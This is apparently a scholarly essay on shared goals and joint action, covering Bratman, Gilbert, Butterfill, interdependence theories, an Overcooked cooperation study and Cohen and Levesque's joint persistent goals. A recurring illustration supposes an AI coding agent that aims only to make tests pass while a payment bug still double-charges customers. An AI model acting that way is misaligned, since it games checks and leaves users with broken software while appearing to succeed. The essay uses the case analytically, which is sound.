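The most demanding grade is Bratman's shared intention, which involves interlocking intentions and meshing subplans. Thomas and Illaria would need something like it if they had to wait for tomorrow's tide. One of them would have to find rollers, both would have to keep the morning free, and they might have to bargain about who sails first. A shared goal in the leaner sense coordinates actions but has no role in planning or bargaining, so Butterfill accepts that painting a house together will probably involve a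 shared intention.

### A goal that nobody intends to reach

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, rejects the idea that a shared intention is made of personal ones. In her example, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way, Ned decides to go only halfway because the climb will be too much for him, but he puts off telling Olive. When Pam asks how far they intend to go, Olive says that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, and would be true even if Olive had also privately decided to go only halfway. If so, people can share an intention that none of them personally intends to carry out.

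According to Gilbert, Ned and Olive still have a joint commitment. People share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", which means roughly that they are to act, as far as possible, like a single agent who intends it. They create the commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed with the others, and this is common knowledge. A person can cancel a personal decision at will, but because this commitment is joint rather than a pair of personal ones, neither Ned nor Olive can cancel the plan to reach the top, or drop out of it without fault, unless the other agrees. Until then, each owes the other the actions that the plan requires.

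Bratman's two singers, who have agreed that neither owes the other anything, are a problem for this view. Gilbert replies that they have made a side-agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. She could say the same of the graduates who may drop out at any time. Her reply is consistent, but it makes the obligations hard to detect, since people who have agreed to ignore their obligations behave just like people who have none. The philosopher Abraham Roth, quoted in Butterfill's handout, suggests a more everyday exception, in which someone is noncommittal about a walk with another person because they suspect the other will be irritable company.

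Experiments have not settled whether ordinary people think as Gilbert does. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) mentions one set of findings presented as support for Gilbert's view, a critic who disputes the method used, and apparently contrasting results from his own work with John Michael.

A better reply to the case of Ned and Olive is that their commitment explains why Olive could complain when Ned sits down, but not where they are walking. They may still owe each other the whole climb, but if both have decided to stop halfway, that is the goal guiding them, and anyone who predicted their route from the shared plan would get it wrong.

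Gilbert accepts that acting together requires a shared goal but disputes what sharing one consists of. On her 2013 definition, which Butterfill's handout reproduces, people act together if and only if they are jointly committed to espousing a certain goal as a body and each acts appropriately towards achieving it in light of that commitment. Her view may be even closer to Bratman's than this suggests, because she holds that a joint commitment gives each party a derived personal commitment, and a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these personal commitments could count as intentions or something like them.

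### Acting together without planning

Butterfill developed his leaner notion of a shared goal with young children in mind. Some psychologists think that joint action helps children learn to understand minds, and they study activities such as tidying up toys together or pulling handles in sequence to make a dog puppet sing. Butterfill argues that joint action cannot play this role if it always involves shared intention and shared intention serves to coordinate people's plans. Coordinating plans with an unfamiliar partner, or for a novel purpose, generally requires the ability to form intentions about the other person's intentions. If children needed that ability before they could act jointly, joint action could do little to explain how they come to understand minds. He therefore rejects the claim that all joint action involves shared intention. Children tidying up toys together need to coordinate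 their actions but not normally their plans.

A defender of shared intention could instead argue that children learn about minds through some lesser form of interaction rather than through joint action, or that infants understand more than Butterfill allows. The psychologist Malinda Carpenter, whom Butterfill's handout quotes, holds that one-year-olds already understand quite a bit about other people's goals and intentions.

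The handout also quotes evidence about planning, which is harder for this defender to accommodate. In one study, three- and five-year-olds did not consider a partner's actions when planning their own, although they did plan when using the apparatus alone. Seven-year-olds did consider the partner. Another study, more favourable to the defender, found that three-year-olds can learn to do this under certain circumstances and that five-year-olds are already quite skilful. But Carpenter herself dates the beginnings of joint action to between 12 and 18 months, so even on the more favourable findings, children seem to act with others well before there is good evidence that they plan with them.

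Some adult activity needs no planning either. Someone lifting a two-handled basket alone holds both handles, while two people lifting it together take one each. Butterfill thinks a shared goal is enough here, because the handles make it obvious what to do and people are practised at lifting things together. The psychologists he takes the example from disagree, and think the lifters need an intentional structure much like Bratman's.

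The leaner notion may include too much, however. Two drivers meet in a narrow street, and each tries to avoid a collision, expects the other to do the same, and expects their combined efforts to succeed. If they act on these expectations, their avoiding a collision is a joint action on Butterfill's account, even if one driver accelerates to make the other brake while secretly preparing to brake if necessary. Butterfill accepts this result. One could construct a gradual series of cases from the drivers to weightier forms of cooperation, and he sees no boundary in it that would matter for understanding children's development.

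Asarnow argues in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* that agents more sophisticated than toddlers can also act together without intentions of Bratman's kind. He imagines a series of creatures that have beliefs and desires but make no plans. The simplest have no desires about one another's behaviour and do little more than act in parallel. Asarnow then adds desires about what other creatures do, and later about what they want. The desires of two of the more advanced creatures can reproduce much of Bratman's structure. Each wants both of them to walk as a result of both their desires to walk, and wants each to continue only if the other does. Each also wants to respond to the other, and wants neither to do anything incompatible with what the other most wants. These desires are openly known to both.

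These creatures could not plan a party together. But Bratman describes two people who spot each other on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street, chat as they walk, and part at 59th Street. He says they briefly share an intention to walk together. Asarnow points out that neither needs to be disposed to plan anything with the other. He argues that if they count as acting together, so do his creatures when their desires happen to stay steady and lead to action.

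One objection is that desires lack the rational pressures that keep intentions steady, so the creatures might stop cooperating at any moment. Asarnow answers that people who plan sometimes ignore those pressures and can still go for walks together. He also describes a creature that forms volitions, his term for decisions about what to do now or very soon. Volitions are steadier than desires but do not support later planning.

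Asarnow defines a volition as a kind of short-range intention, so a critic could say that his account still relies on intentions, only shorter-range ones. His argument would still work against the view that joint activity requires long-term planning. It does not count against the view that joint activity requires a shared goal, because he describes his creatures' beliefs and desires as specifying a shared goal that they both aim at.

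### Conscripts and employees

Most of these examples involve two willing participants. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro objects that theories built on such cases do not apply to what he calls massively shared agency. A factory or a conscript army probably includes some people who are not committed to its success. Many conscripts would gladly go home however the war turned out, yet the army seems to fight it together.

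An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply. The United States pays for more physics research in order to win the space race with the Soviet Union. A graduate student who benefits from the money works on rockets and satellites, but cares only about a career, a family and a mortgage. The student belongs to the country and does useful work towards its goal, but lacks the commitment to it that a participant in a shared activity would arguably have. A reluctant conscript could likewise contribute to a war without sharing the goal of winning it, though he may share a more immediate goal with the soldiers beside him, such as getting the whole platoon home alive.

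If most of the soldiers are reluctant, the reply implies that only the generals and a few enthusiasts are fighting the war together, which is not how anyone would describe it. A collective goal fits the case better. Orders and the threat of punishment coordinate the conscripts' actions in a way that would normally help to win the war, so victory is a collective goal of those actions even if few of the conscripts care about it. Shapiro's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that every participant must hold the goal, but it does not show that a large enterprise can do without a collective goal.

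### Three recipes for washing the dishes

Toddlers, house painters and conscripts may act together in different ways. Butterfill's 2025 paper defends a similar pluralism about shared intention. The paper leaves aside whether joint action requires shared intention, and argues that philosophers need three different strategies for explaining what a shared intention is. A shared intention could be one intention that belongs to several people, in the way that siblings share a parent. It could belong to a larger subject of which those people are parts, as a barrier formed by protesters is distinct from the protesters themselves. Or it could be a structure of individual intentions, as Bratman thinks.

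Butterfill argues that people can put any of these theories into practice. Two people facing a growing pile of dirty dishes could read one of the philosophers concerned, then think and act as though the theory were true of them until it became a habit. He holds that, without some overriding reason to think otherwise, it would then be reasonable to accept that the theory could be true of them. Other pairs could do the same with the other theories, so no single strategy would cover everyone.

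Butterfill anticipates the reply that two people who follow a recipe together may already share an intention to follow it. In that case, living out a theory could not be the source of all shared intention. He also concedes that his conclusion seems to mean that anything goes. To avoid this, he proposes that theorists say what they want to explain in terms that do not presuppose their own theories. Someone who accepts his argument should doubt that examples such as walking and painting can single out one correct grade of sharing. But all three recipes give the couple the same goal, that the two of them wash the dishes. The recipes differ over what kind of subject has the intention.

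### How much sharing the argument supports

For small groups whose members take part willingly, the argument by elimination supports a shared goal roughly like the one Butterfill describes. Matching goals are not enough, as the example of the graduates without a pact shows. A collective goal is not enough either, because Thomas and Illaria could serve one by pulling on the rope even if neither knew that anyone else was there. Each sister on the plane believes the other is trying to block the aisle and acts on that belief, while each stranger expects only that the other will not move.

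The premises do not require the sisters to make plans, form intentions about each other's intentions or owe each other anything. The argument therefore does not establish that joint activity requires a shared intention of Bratman's or Gilbert's kind, though people may still need one for longer projects. It also does not establish that Butterfill's exact conditions are necessary. He offers them only as sufficient, and allows that people may sometimes share a goal without being able to identify one another in the way he describes. Finally, the argument works by elimination, so it could fail if someone finds another explanation of what the sisters have and the strangers lack.

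A person may want a fault in a payment program removed, while an AI agent aims only to pass the tests. If the argument is right, the two are not removing the fault together, though they might share the nearer goal of getting the tests to pass. Removing the fault could also be a collective goal of their actions, provided the instructions and tests coordinate those actions well enough that the fault would normally disappear.

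## Interdependence theories and the place they give to goals

Interdependence is an obvious alternative to a shared goal for explaining what the sisters on the plane have and the strangers lack, because people who act together usually need each other. But mutual need alone cannot explain the difference, since the two strangers also need each other to block the aisle. Several researchers have built richer theories of interdependence, and one of these might explain it.

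Interdependence theories have little in common beyond the name. For Bratman, two intentions are interdependent when each persists only if the other does. The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley look at what people gain from each other's choices. Morton Deutsch, another social psychologist, looks at how people's goals are related. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who design robots that work with people, look at what each party needs from the other to get a job done.

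### Thibaut and Kelley on outcomes

Thibaut and Kelley published their theory in 1959 and extended it in 1978. Their main tool is the outcome matrix, a table of what each person gains from every combination of choices. Suppose Rosa bakes bread and Karim makes cheese. On Saturday each must choose between market A and market B without being able to ask the other. Customers at both markets want bread and cheese together and will buy neither alone, and market A has more customers. In hundreds of pounds, with Rosa's takings first, the matrix is:

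| | Karim goes to A | Karim goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa goes to A | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Rosa goes to B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Kelley and Thibaut measure dependence by asking where the variation in a person's outcomes comes from. Rosa's takings average 2 if she goes to A and 1 if she goes to B, so her own choice makes a difference of 1. Karim's choice also makes a difference of 1 to her average. But she averages 3 when they choose the same market and 0 when they choose different ones, a difference of 3. Each source's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its difference, which gives 1, 1 and 9. Ten elevenths of the variation in Rosa's takings therefore depends at least partly on Karim's choice. His takings depend on her choice to the same degree, so the two are highly and equally dependent.

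Two people can depend on each other this much and still want opposite things. Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues (1997) use Kelley and Thibaut's term "correspondence of outcomes" for how far partners' preferences about combinations of their behaviour agree or conflict. Rosa and Karim's outcomes correspond perfectly, because whatever is better for one is better for the other. When outcomes do not correspond, the situation resembles a social dilemma, in which both partners would do better if each gave something up, but each is tempted not to.

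Two flatmates must each decide whether to spend an hour cleaning the kitchen. If both clean, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gains 0 and the other gains 4. Each flatmate does better by not cleaning, whatever the other does. Kelley and Thibaut call this set of payoffs the given matrix, which represents what each person would prefer out of immediate self-interest. If each flatmate cares about the other's gains as much as their own, both cleaning is worth 6 to each of them, one cleaning 4, and neither cleaning 2. Now each does better by cleaning, whatever the other does. These new values make up the effective matrix, which guides behaviour, and psychologists call the change from the given matrix to the effective one the transformation of motivation.

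Later researchers have mostly studied this change in close relationships. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) propose that commitment and trust are central to it. Chen (2024), in *Are there cross cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process*, notes the assumption in this work that everyone's first impulse in a conflict of interest is self-oriented and that concern for the partner then overrides it. The theory therefore represents concern for another person as a change in how much each individual values the outcomes.

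### The same matrix for partners and strangers

Suppose first that Rosa and Karim are married and run a single stall selling cheese sandwiches. They set out separately, neither can phone the other, and they always split the takings equally. Then suppose instead that they are strangers. Rosa wants to sell her bread and Karim wants to sell his cheese, and each knows from experience that a trader like the other will be choosing between the same two markets. The matrix is the same in both cases. This gives an argument for the charge that interdependence theories leave the goal out:

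1. A theory of interdependence describes how each party's actions affect what the other can do or gains.
2. Partners and strangers can affect each other in exactly the same way.
3. The partners can have a shared goal when the strangers do not.
4. So nobody can tell from the interdependence alone whether two parties share a goal.
5. If joint activity requires a shared goal, interdependence is therefore not enough to make an activity joint.

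A follower of Thibaut and Kelley would probably dispute the second premise. A married couple care about each other's income, so their effective matrix should differ from that of two strangers. It does differ, but each of them still faces the same choice. If each values the other's income as much as their own, every number in the matrix doubles, so both going to A is worth 8 to each and both going to B is worth 4. The transformation makes a difference to the flatmates because it overrides a selfish preference, and Rosa and Karim have no such preference to override.

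An interdependence theorist could also write the goal into the matrix. If the couple's goal is to run their stall at market A and nowhere else, meeting at B is worth nothing to them, and the entry for B becomes 0. Going to A is then at least as good for each of them as going to B, whatever the other does. But the theorist has to find out the couple's goal before filling in that entry. A matrix can include a goal's effects on what people want, but two equal numbers in a cell don't show whether the two people share one success or each have a separate one.

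### Why both should choose market A

It is hard to derive from the matrix the seemingly obvious conclusion that both traders should go to market A. In standard game theory, each player looks for the best reply to what the other will do. Rosa's best reply is to go wherever Karim goes, which brings her 4 at A or 2 at B, instead of 0. Meeting at A and meeting at B are therefore both stable, in the sense that neither trader would gain by switching alone.

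Rosa could try to estimate the probability *p* that Karim will go to A. Her expected takings are 4*p* at A and 2(1 − *p*) at B, so she should go to A if *p* is greater than one third. But Karim is trying to make the same calculation about her, so his choice depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. If each is confident that the other will go to B, each has good reason to go there, and both expectations will be correct. Best-reply reasoning does not rule out this outcome, even if both know the whole matrix and know that the other knows it.

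One possible reply reaches the right answer from a false premise. It holds that if Rosa has no idea what Karim will do, she should treat his two options as equally likely. She can then expect 2 at A and 1 at B, so she goes to A, and Karim does the same. But Karim is reasoning exactly as she is and is certain to choose A. If Rosa realised this, she would have to give up the premise that led her to A.

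Team reasoning, a theory that the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, avoids the problem by having each person ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what you will do?" Rosa first compares the four combinations of choices by how good each is for the two of them, and finds that both going to A is best. She then identifies her part in that combination, which is going to A, and does it, provided she can rely on Karim to reason the same way. She doesn't need to predict his choice separately, because it is part of the combination she has picked.

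Team reasoning differs from the transformation of motivation. A person whose motivation has changed values the outcomes differently but still asks what to do as an individual. A team reasoner can keep the same values and still reach a different conclusion, because she compares combinations of actions. The matrix gives the values but doesn't show whether Rosa and Karim are each asking what "I" should do or what "we" should do. Partners are more likely to ask what "we" should do, but two strangers could ask it too.

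Team reasoning also needs a goal. Choosing the best combination for the pair is easy when outcomes correspond perfectly, as they do for Rosa and Karim, but harder for the flatmates. Suppose the one who leaves the cleaning to the other now gains 9 instead of 4. If the flatmates want the highest total, they should leave all the cleaning to one of them, since 9 is more than the 6 they gain together when both clean. They should both clean if they want to gain equally. The flatmates can use team reasoning to work out how to pursue either goal, but not to choose between them.

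An observer who finds both traders at market A cannot conclude that they reasoned as a team. They may both have gone there out of habit, or because the council's website calls it the main market. The example therefore supports the objection to the outcome matrix, but it does not show that only a shared goal could get people to A.

### Deutsch on how goals are related

The charge looks much weaker against Deutsch, who defines interdependence in terms of goals. In papers published in 1949, he distinguished two ways people's goals can be linked. If you reach your goal, I am more likely to reach mine under positive interdependence and less likely to under negative interdependence. If your success makes no difference to mine, our goals are independent. A teacher creates positive interdependence by giving a group of students one grade for their joint work, and negative interdependence by reserving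 the top grade for whoever does best.

In *A Personal Perspective on the Development of Social Psychology*, Deutsch (1999) traces the theory to his worries about nuclear war. He returned to graduate study shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and began by imagining how the nations on the new United Nations Security Council might deal with one another. At Kurt Lewin's research centre at MIT, where Thibaut was a fellow student, he turned this into a general question about cooperation and competition among people, groups or nations.

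People's beliefs about their goals matter here, as well as how the goals are actually related. In *Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition*, Tjosvold and Johnson (2000) say the central claim is that group members' beliefs about how their goals are related strongly affect how they deal with one another and how well they do. They cite meta-analyses of hundreds of studies in which people with cooperative goals communicated more and went on to be more productive. They add that more recent work finds such people more open-minded in discussing opposing views. Deutsch reports similarly consistent findings from research on schools, where students who learn cooperatively usually learn more and become more committed to one another.

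This is good evidence that linking people's goals changes how they behave, but it does not separate the effect of linked goals from the effect of a shared one. A teacher who grades a group as a whole normally also gives it something to produce together, such as a presentation. The students then have both positively related goals and a shared goal, and either could have produced the results.

Rosa and Karim show that people can have positively interdependent goals without sharing a single goal. When they are strangers, she sells her bread exactly when he sells his cheese, so their goals are interdependent but separate. When they are partners, they have a single goal, which they reach or miss together. Deutsch's definition classes both cases as positive interdependence. His theory therefore does include goals, but the argument still applies to it because those goals can remain separate.

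The definition also leaves open which of a person's goals to consider. Deutsch's *Cooperation, Competition, and Conflict* (2014) opens with his five-year-old son and a friend fighting over a water hose in a garden. Each wanted to water the flowers first. They ended up punching each other, and neither watered anything. Their goals were negatively related if each boy's goal was to go first, because only one of them could, but positively related if it was to get the flowers watered, and then taking turns would have served both. Deutsch attributes the fight to their competitive approach, which suggests that the relation between people's goals depends partly on how they see those goals.

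Goals are also positively related when a person wants the payment program to stop charging customers twice and an AI agent aims only to pass the tests, so the person has some reason to expect cooperation. But the relation is only statistical. The program can pass the tests and still charge a customer twice when the bank takes twelve seconds to reply.

### Johnson and Bradshaw on people and machines

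Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, wanted a theory that engineers could use to build robots that work with people. They quote Thibaut and Kelley's remark that in any pair "each one has some power over the other", but consider it too narrow because it covers only how one person's behaviour affects another's outcomes. They begin instead with capacity, all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A party that lacks any of these is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage such dependencies in a joint activity.

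Some dependencies are required, or "hard". A robot that cannot open doors needs someone to open them. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", and arise when the parties could manage separately but would do better with help. A colleague who says "Watch your step" or "I'm running late" is managing a soft dependency. Johnson and colleagues have observed that handling soft dependencies well often distinguishes great teams from good ones. Managing one dependency can also create another. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around obstacles then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

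The parties manage their dependencies through three relations. Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's situation and knowledge. Predictability means that each acts regularly enough that the other can plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, for example by giving an order, a suggestion or a warning. All three can run in both directions, although people and machines will seldom have them to the same degree.

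To find out which relations a design needs, Johnson and colleagues list the steps of a task in an interdependence analysis table. For each step they assess how well one party can perform it and how much another could help. Their simplest example comes from earlier work by the roboticist Terrence Fong on a robot that drives itself around but sometimes misjudges what it can drive over. In words instead of their colour codes, one row looks like this:

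| Step | Capacity needed | Robot, as performer | Person, as supporter | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Judging whether an obstacle is passable | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make the judgement more reliable | The person can see the obstacle; the robot predictably asks for help before going on; the person's answer changes what the robot does |

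Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed the person a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. The dependency is therefore soft, and the row shows how a designer can use it without making the robot wait indefinitely.

The team that developed the method used it in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first automated the grasp completely, but it kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. They then let the operator preview each step, change it, repeat it or skip it. In the five competition runs of the hose task, they used 50 of these automated sequences. Half needed no intervention,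 eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. They won the competition with 52 points, against 39 for the runners-up. The result of a single competition cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the team's skill, but the failed grasp and its repair are good evidence that observability and directability mattered.

None of this required anyone to explain what it would mean for the robot to share the operator's goal. DARPA had set the task, and the team designed everything else around it. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of interdependence assumes a joint activity. They compare interdependence to a train in which the engine pulls the cargo car and the car carries the load. If there were no joint activity of moving cargo, they observe, the engine could leave without the car. Their account of joint activity draws partly on Gary Klein and colleagues,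 who base it on an agreement to work together that they call the basic compact.

Two of the framework's designers later made the role of the goal explicit. They count an activity as teamwork only if the work makes the participants interdependent and they intend to work jointly towards a common goal. This excludes opponents in a match, who are interdependent but want opposite results, and motorists on a busy road, who adjust to one another but are going to different places. On this account, teamwork starts with a shared goal. The goal, the demands of the work and the relations between the participants together lead to a rough plan, and carrying out its joint parts makes the participants interdependent.

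The goal is therefore an input to the framework, and the three relations do not explain it. Motorists have all three, since they signal before turning, keep to their lanes, and let another driver in when he waves. They lack a common goal, which the designers had to add as a separate condition because better signalling would not have supplied it. Johnson and colleagues do suggest that goal negotiation could be a form of mutual directability. That would let the parties change each other's goals, but it would not explain what makes the resulting goal shared.

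Economists who study AI agents divide the problem in a similar way. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, start from a 1990 definition of coordination as managing interdependencies between activities "to achieve a goal". Activities are interdependent when one needs another's output, when both need the same resource, or when they must happen at related times. They point out that this definition sets aside the actors' individual goals, which they discuss separately under cooperation. In their example of a road network, drivers have to settle which side to drive on, but they also need a reason to stay on it when crossing over would let them overtake. An algorithm can assign coding tasks to a group of AI agents in the right order without settling whether each agent will aim at what the person wanted.

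Leaving out the goal may be sensible for an engineer, since the client or user normally supplies it. The omission is a problem only for someone who uses observability, predictability and directability to explain what makes an activity joint. These three relations can still help a person find out what an agent is aiming at. For instance, the person can tell the coding agent about the twelve-second reply and watch whether it goes back to work.

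### Measuring interdependence in a cooking game

Researchers can take a team's goal as given and ask how much its members rely on each other to reach it. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) develops a measure of this reliance and applies it to people playing the cooking game Overcooked with AI agents. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Researchers usually judge agents in this game by the total reward, and have taken high rewards to show that the agents cooperate.

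The measure uses STRIPS, a notation for planning problems from 1971. STRIPS describes an action by the facts that must be true beforehand (its preconditions), the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence when one cook's action, *g*, makes true what the other cook's later action, *r*, requires, in symbols add(*g*) ⊆ pre(*r*). If a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up, the person is the giver and the agent is the receiver.

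Such handovers can be pointless, so the definition adds two conditions. An interdependence is *goal-reaching* if the object ends up in a state that belongs to the goal, as an onion does when it becomes part of a delivered soup. It is *non-looping* if the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver had not held it in that state before. This excludes cases where two cooks pass an onion back and forth. An interdependence that meets both conditions is *constructive*, and the measure of cooperation is the number of constructive interdependences.

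Biswas and colleagues tested four kinds of agent: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. The developers of each generated a varied set of artificial partners, then trained the agent to earn as much reward as possible with them so that it could play with someone new. The tests used two kitchens. In one, cooperation is required because the layout divides the work so that neither cook can make soup alone. In the other, cooperation is optional because one cook can do everything, although it is quicker if one passes onions over a central counter and the other picks them up.

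In the optional kitchen, the researchers first paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. The COLE agent averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with the 4.425 that a partner following the same strategy would have produced. The MEP agent averaged 0.83 out of a possible 6.59, and the other two agents had none. The agents ignored between 76 and 100 per cent of the scripted partner's openings.

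The researchers then recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Nearly two thirds of the students had never played the game. After a practice round, each played 16 rounds with trained agents. The table gives the averages. "Ignored" is the share of the person's openings that the agent did not take up.

| Agent | Reward (optional) | Constructive (optional) | Ignored (optional) | Reward (required) | Constructive (required) | Ignored (required) |
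|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where cooperation was required but only 0.19 where it was optional. The teams with COLE agents earned more in the optional kitchen than in the required one, though they made only about a sixth as many constructive handovers there. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward reliably indicates cooperation only when the task requires it.

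The result for the required kitchen is less informative than it looks. For all four agents, the averages work out to one constructive handover for about every five points of reward. We would expect this if every soup needs the same number of items passed across the counter, and counting handovers would then be close to counting soups. The optional kitchen is a better test. Teams there earned between 23 and 54 points per constructive handover, so we can't infer much from the reward about how much the cooks relied on each other.

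The players did not see the problem clearly. After rounds in the optional kitchen, they rated the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work with it at 3.33 out of 5 on average, and the statement that it had tried to work with them at 3.31, both slightly above the neutral score of 3. The statistical tests treat 169 answers from a few dozen people as independent, so the difference from neutral may be less certain than reported. But we would certainly expect lower ratings from people who knew that their partners were ignoring most of their openings.

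Some of those openings may not have been invitations, because the measure counts putting an onion on the counter as an opening even if the player only wanted free hands. This could inflate the percentages for human players, but not the result with the scripted partner, which always used the counter to pass onions on.

Biswas and colleagues think the agents learned to work alone because solo strategies already earn a good reward, so training rarely leads them to discover cooperative strategies. In a preliminary experiment, they added a bonus for constructive interdependence to the reward while training three of the four kinds of agent. Constructive handovers increased steadily over five million time steps, and the task reward stayed about the same. They report these results only for training, so it is unclear whether people would find the new agents better partners. All of these agents are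 small programs trained for one game, so the percentages may not carry over to agents based on large language models.

The study complements the example of the two markets, in which Rosa and Karim, as strangers, depend on each other completely without sharing a goal. In the optional kitchen, the person and the agent both work towards delivered soups and receive the same reward for them, but they hardly depend on each other. If interdependence and a common outcome can each occur without the other, we can't measure one by measuring the other.

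Researchers also can't use the measure to find out what a team's goal is, because they have to enter the goal before they can count anything. Biswas and colleagues describe constructive interdependence as reliance on each other's actions "to achieve the shared goal", but they take that goal from the rules of the game. Two cooks who each wanted only to fill their own quota of soups, and used whatever onions they found on the counter, could score the same as two cooks who were making soup together.

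This does little harm in a kitchen with fixed rules, but suppose a researcher applied the measure to the repair of the payment program. The person's report of the double charges makes the agent's change possible, and the change makes the tests pass. If the researcher enters "all tests pass" as the goal, the handover from person to agent counts as constructive. But a slow enough bank still causes a second charge, so the handover does not count if she enters "no customer pays twice for one order", even though the person and the agent have done exactly the same things.

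## Joint commitments and shared plans as formal models of a team's goal

Around 1990, computer scientists who wanted machines to work in teams had to decide what it takes for a team to have a goal before they could build programs that pursue one. Researchers still build on two of their answers. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define a joint commitment to an outcome, and Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus define a plan that several agents share.

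*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) first contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team, with a convoy, whose drivers seem to act more like a single agent. Teamwork adds overhead, but it lets members share the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already set out the formal definitions.

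### A convoy to a closed campsite

Priya and Leo are driving separate cars to a campsite that only Priya can find, so she leads. Each intends that both cars get there tonight, and each knows that the other intends it. On the way, Priya hears that a flood has closed the campsite. She can't rationally pursue a goal she believes is impossible, so she gives it up. If these openly known intentions are all they have, nothing prevents her from taking the next exit home while Leo, who hasn't heard the news, drives on.

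The arrangement is fragile even if the campsite is open and both drivers are considerate. If Priya turns off to check a tyre, Leo may conclude that she has given up and make other plans. Priya can foresee this, so she may be afraid to stop. Levesque and colleagues use a similar example, in which one driver leads another home. They conclude, "Individual intentions do not a convoy make," criticising earlier definitions on which each party will do its part as long as the other does.

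### Joint persistent goals

In the definitions, ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEL and GOAL stand for an agent's beliefs and goals. MB stands for mutual belief, which has the same layers as common knowledge but can be mistaken.

A single agent x has a *persistent goal* that p, for a reason q, when:

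BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL([BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)], GOAL(x, ◇p))

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. Agent x keeps wanting this until x believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for wanting it no longer holds.

This definition can be extended to two agents by treating them as one. Belief becomes mutual belief, and the goal becomes one they mutually believe they both have. They must then keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or pointless. Priya drops the goal as soon as she hears the news, before Leo knows anything, so she doesn't keep it for as long as the extended definition requires. The definition therefore implies that she and Leo had no joint commitment even during the first hour.

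Levesque and colleagues solve this by requiring something weaker of each member while the commitment lasts. An agent x has a *weak achievement goal* that p, relative to y, when one of these clauses is true:

1. ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p). x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to be.
2. BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)). x believes that p is true, and wants both to believe it mutually.
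3. BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)). x believes that p is impossible, and wants both to believe that mutually.
4. BEL(x, ¬q) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, ¬q)). x believes that the reason has gone, and wants both to believe that mutually.

The 1990 definition has the first three clauses. Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* also includes the fourth. Without it, an agent who privately learned that the reason no longer held would have to keep pursuing p until the other agent knew too.

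Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* that p, for a reason q, when:

1. MB(x, y, ¬p). They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. MB(x, y, GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ GOAL(y, ◇p)). They mutually believe that both want it to be true.
3. Until MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), they go on mutually believing that each has a weak achievement goal that p, relative to the other.

Let p be that both cars reach the campsite tonight. When Priya hears that the campsite is closed, Leo has not heard, so none of the three mutual beliefs that could end the commitment exists yet. She must therefore still have a weak achievement goal. It cannot be the first kind, wanting p, because she now believes p is impossible and the theory requires an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs. She doesn't believe that they have arrived or that their reason for going has lapsed, which rules out the second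 and fourth. Only the third is left, so she must want Leo to know that the campsite is closed, and keep wanting this until they mutually believe it. The duty to inform therefore follows from the definition, and the drivers do not need a separate agreement about it.

Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends when Priya gives up on the campsite, but she still has the goal of telling Leo, which keeps the convoy together. Leo can keep driving when she turns off to check a tyre, because he knows that she is either still heading for the campsite or will tell him that she isn't. He isn't entitled to give up the goal merely because he suspects that she has.

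The business-school graduates who made no pact have no joint persistent goal, because none of them is committed to telling the rest if the goal of helping humanity turns out to be hopeless.

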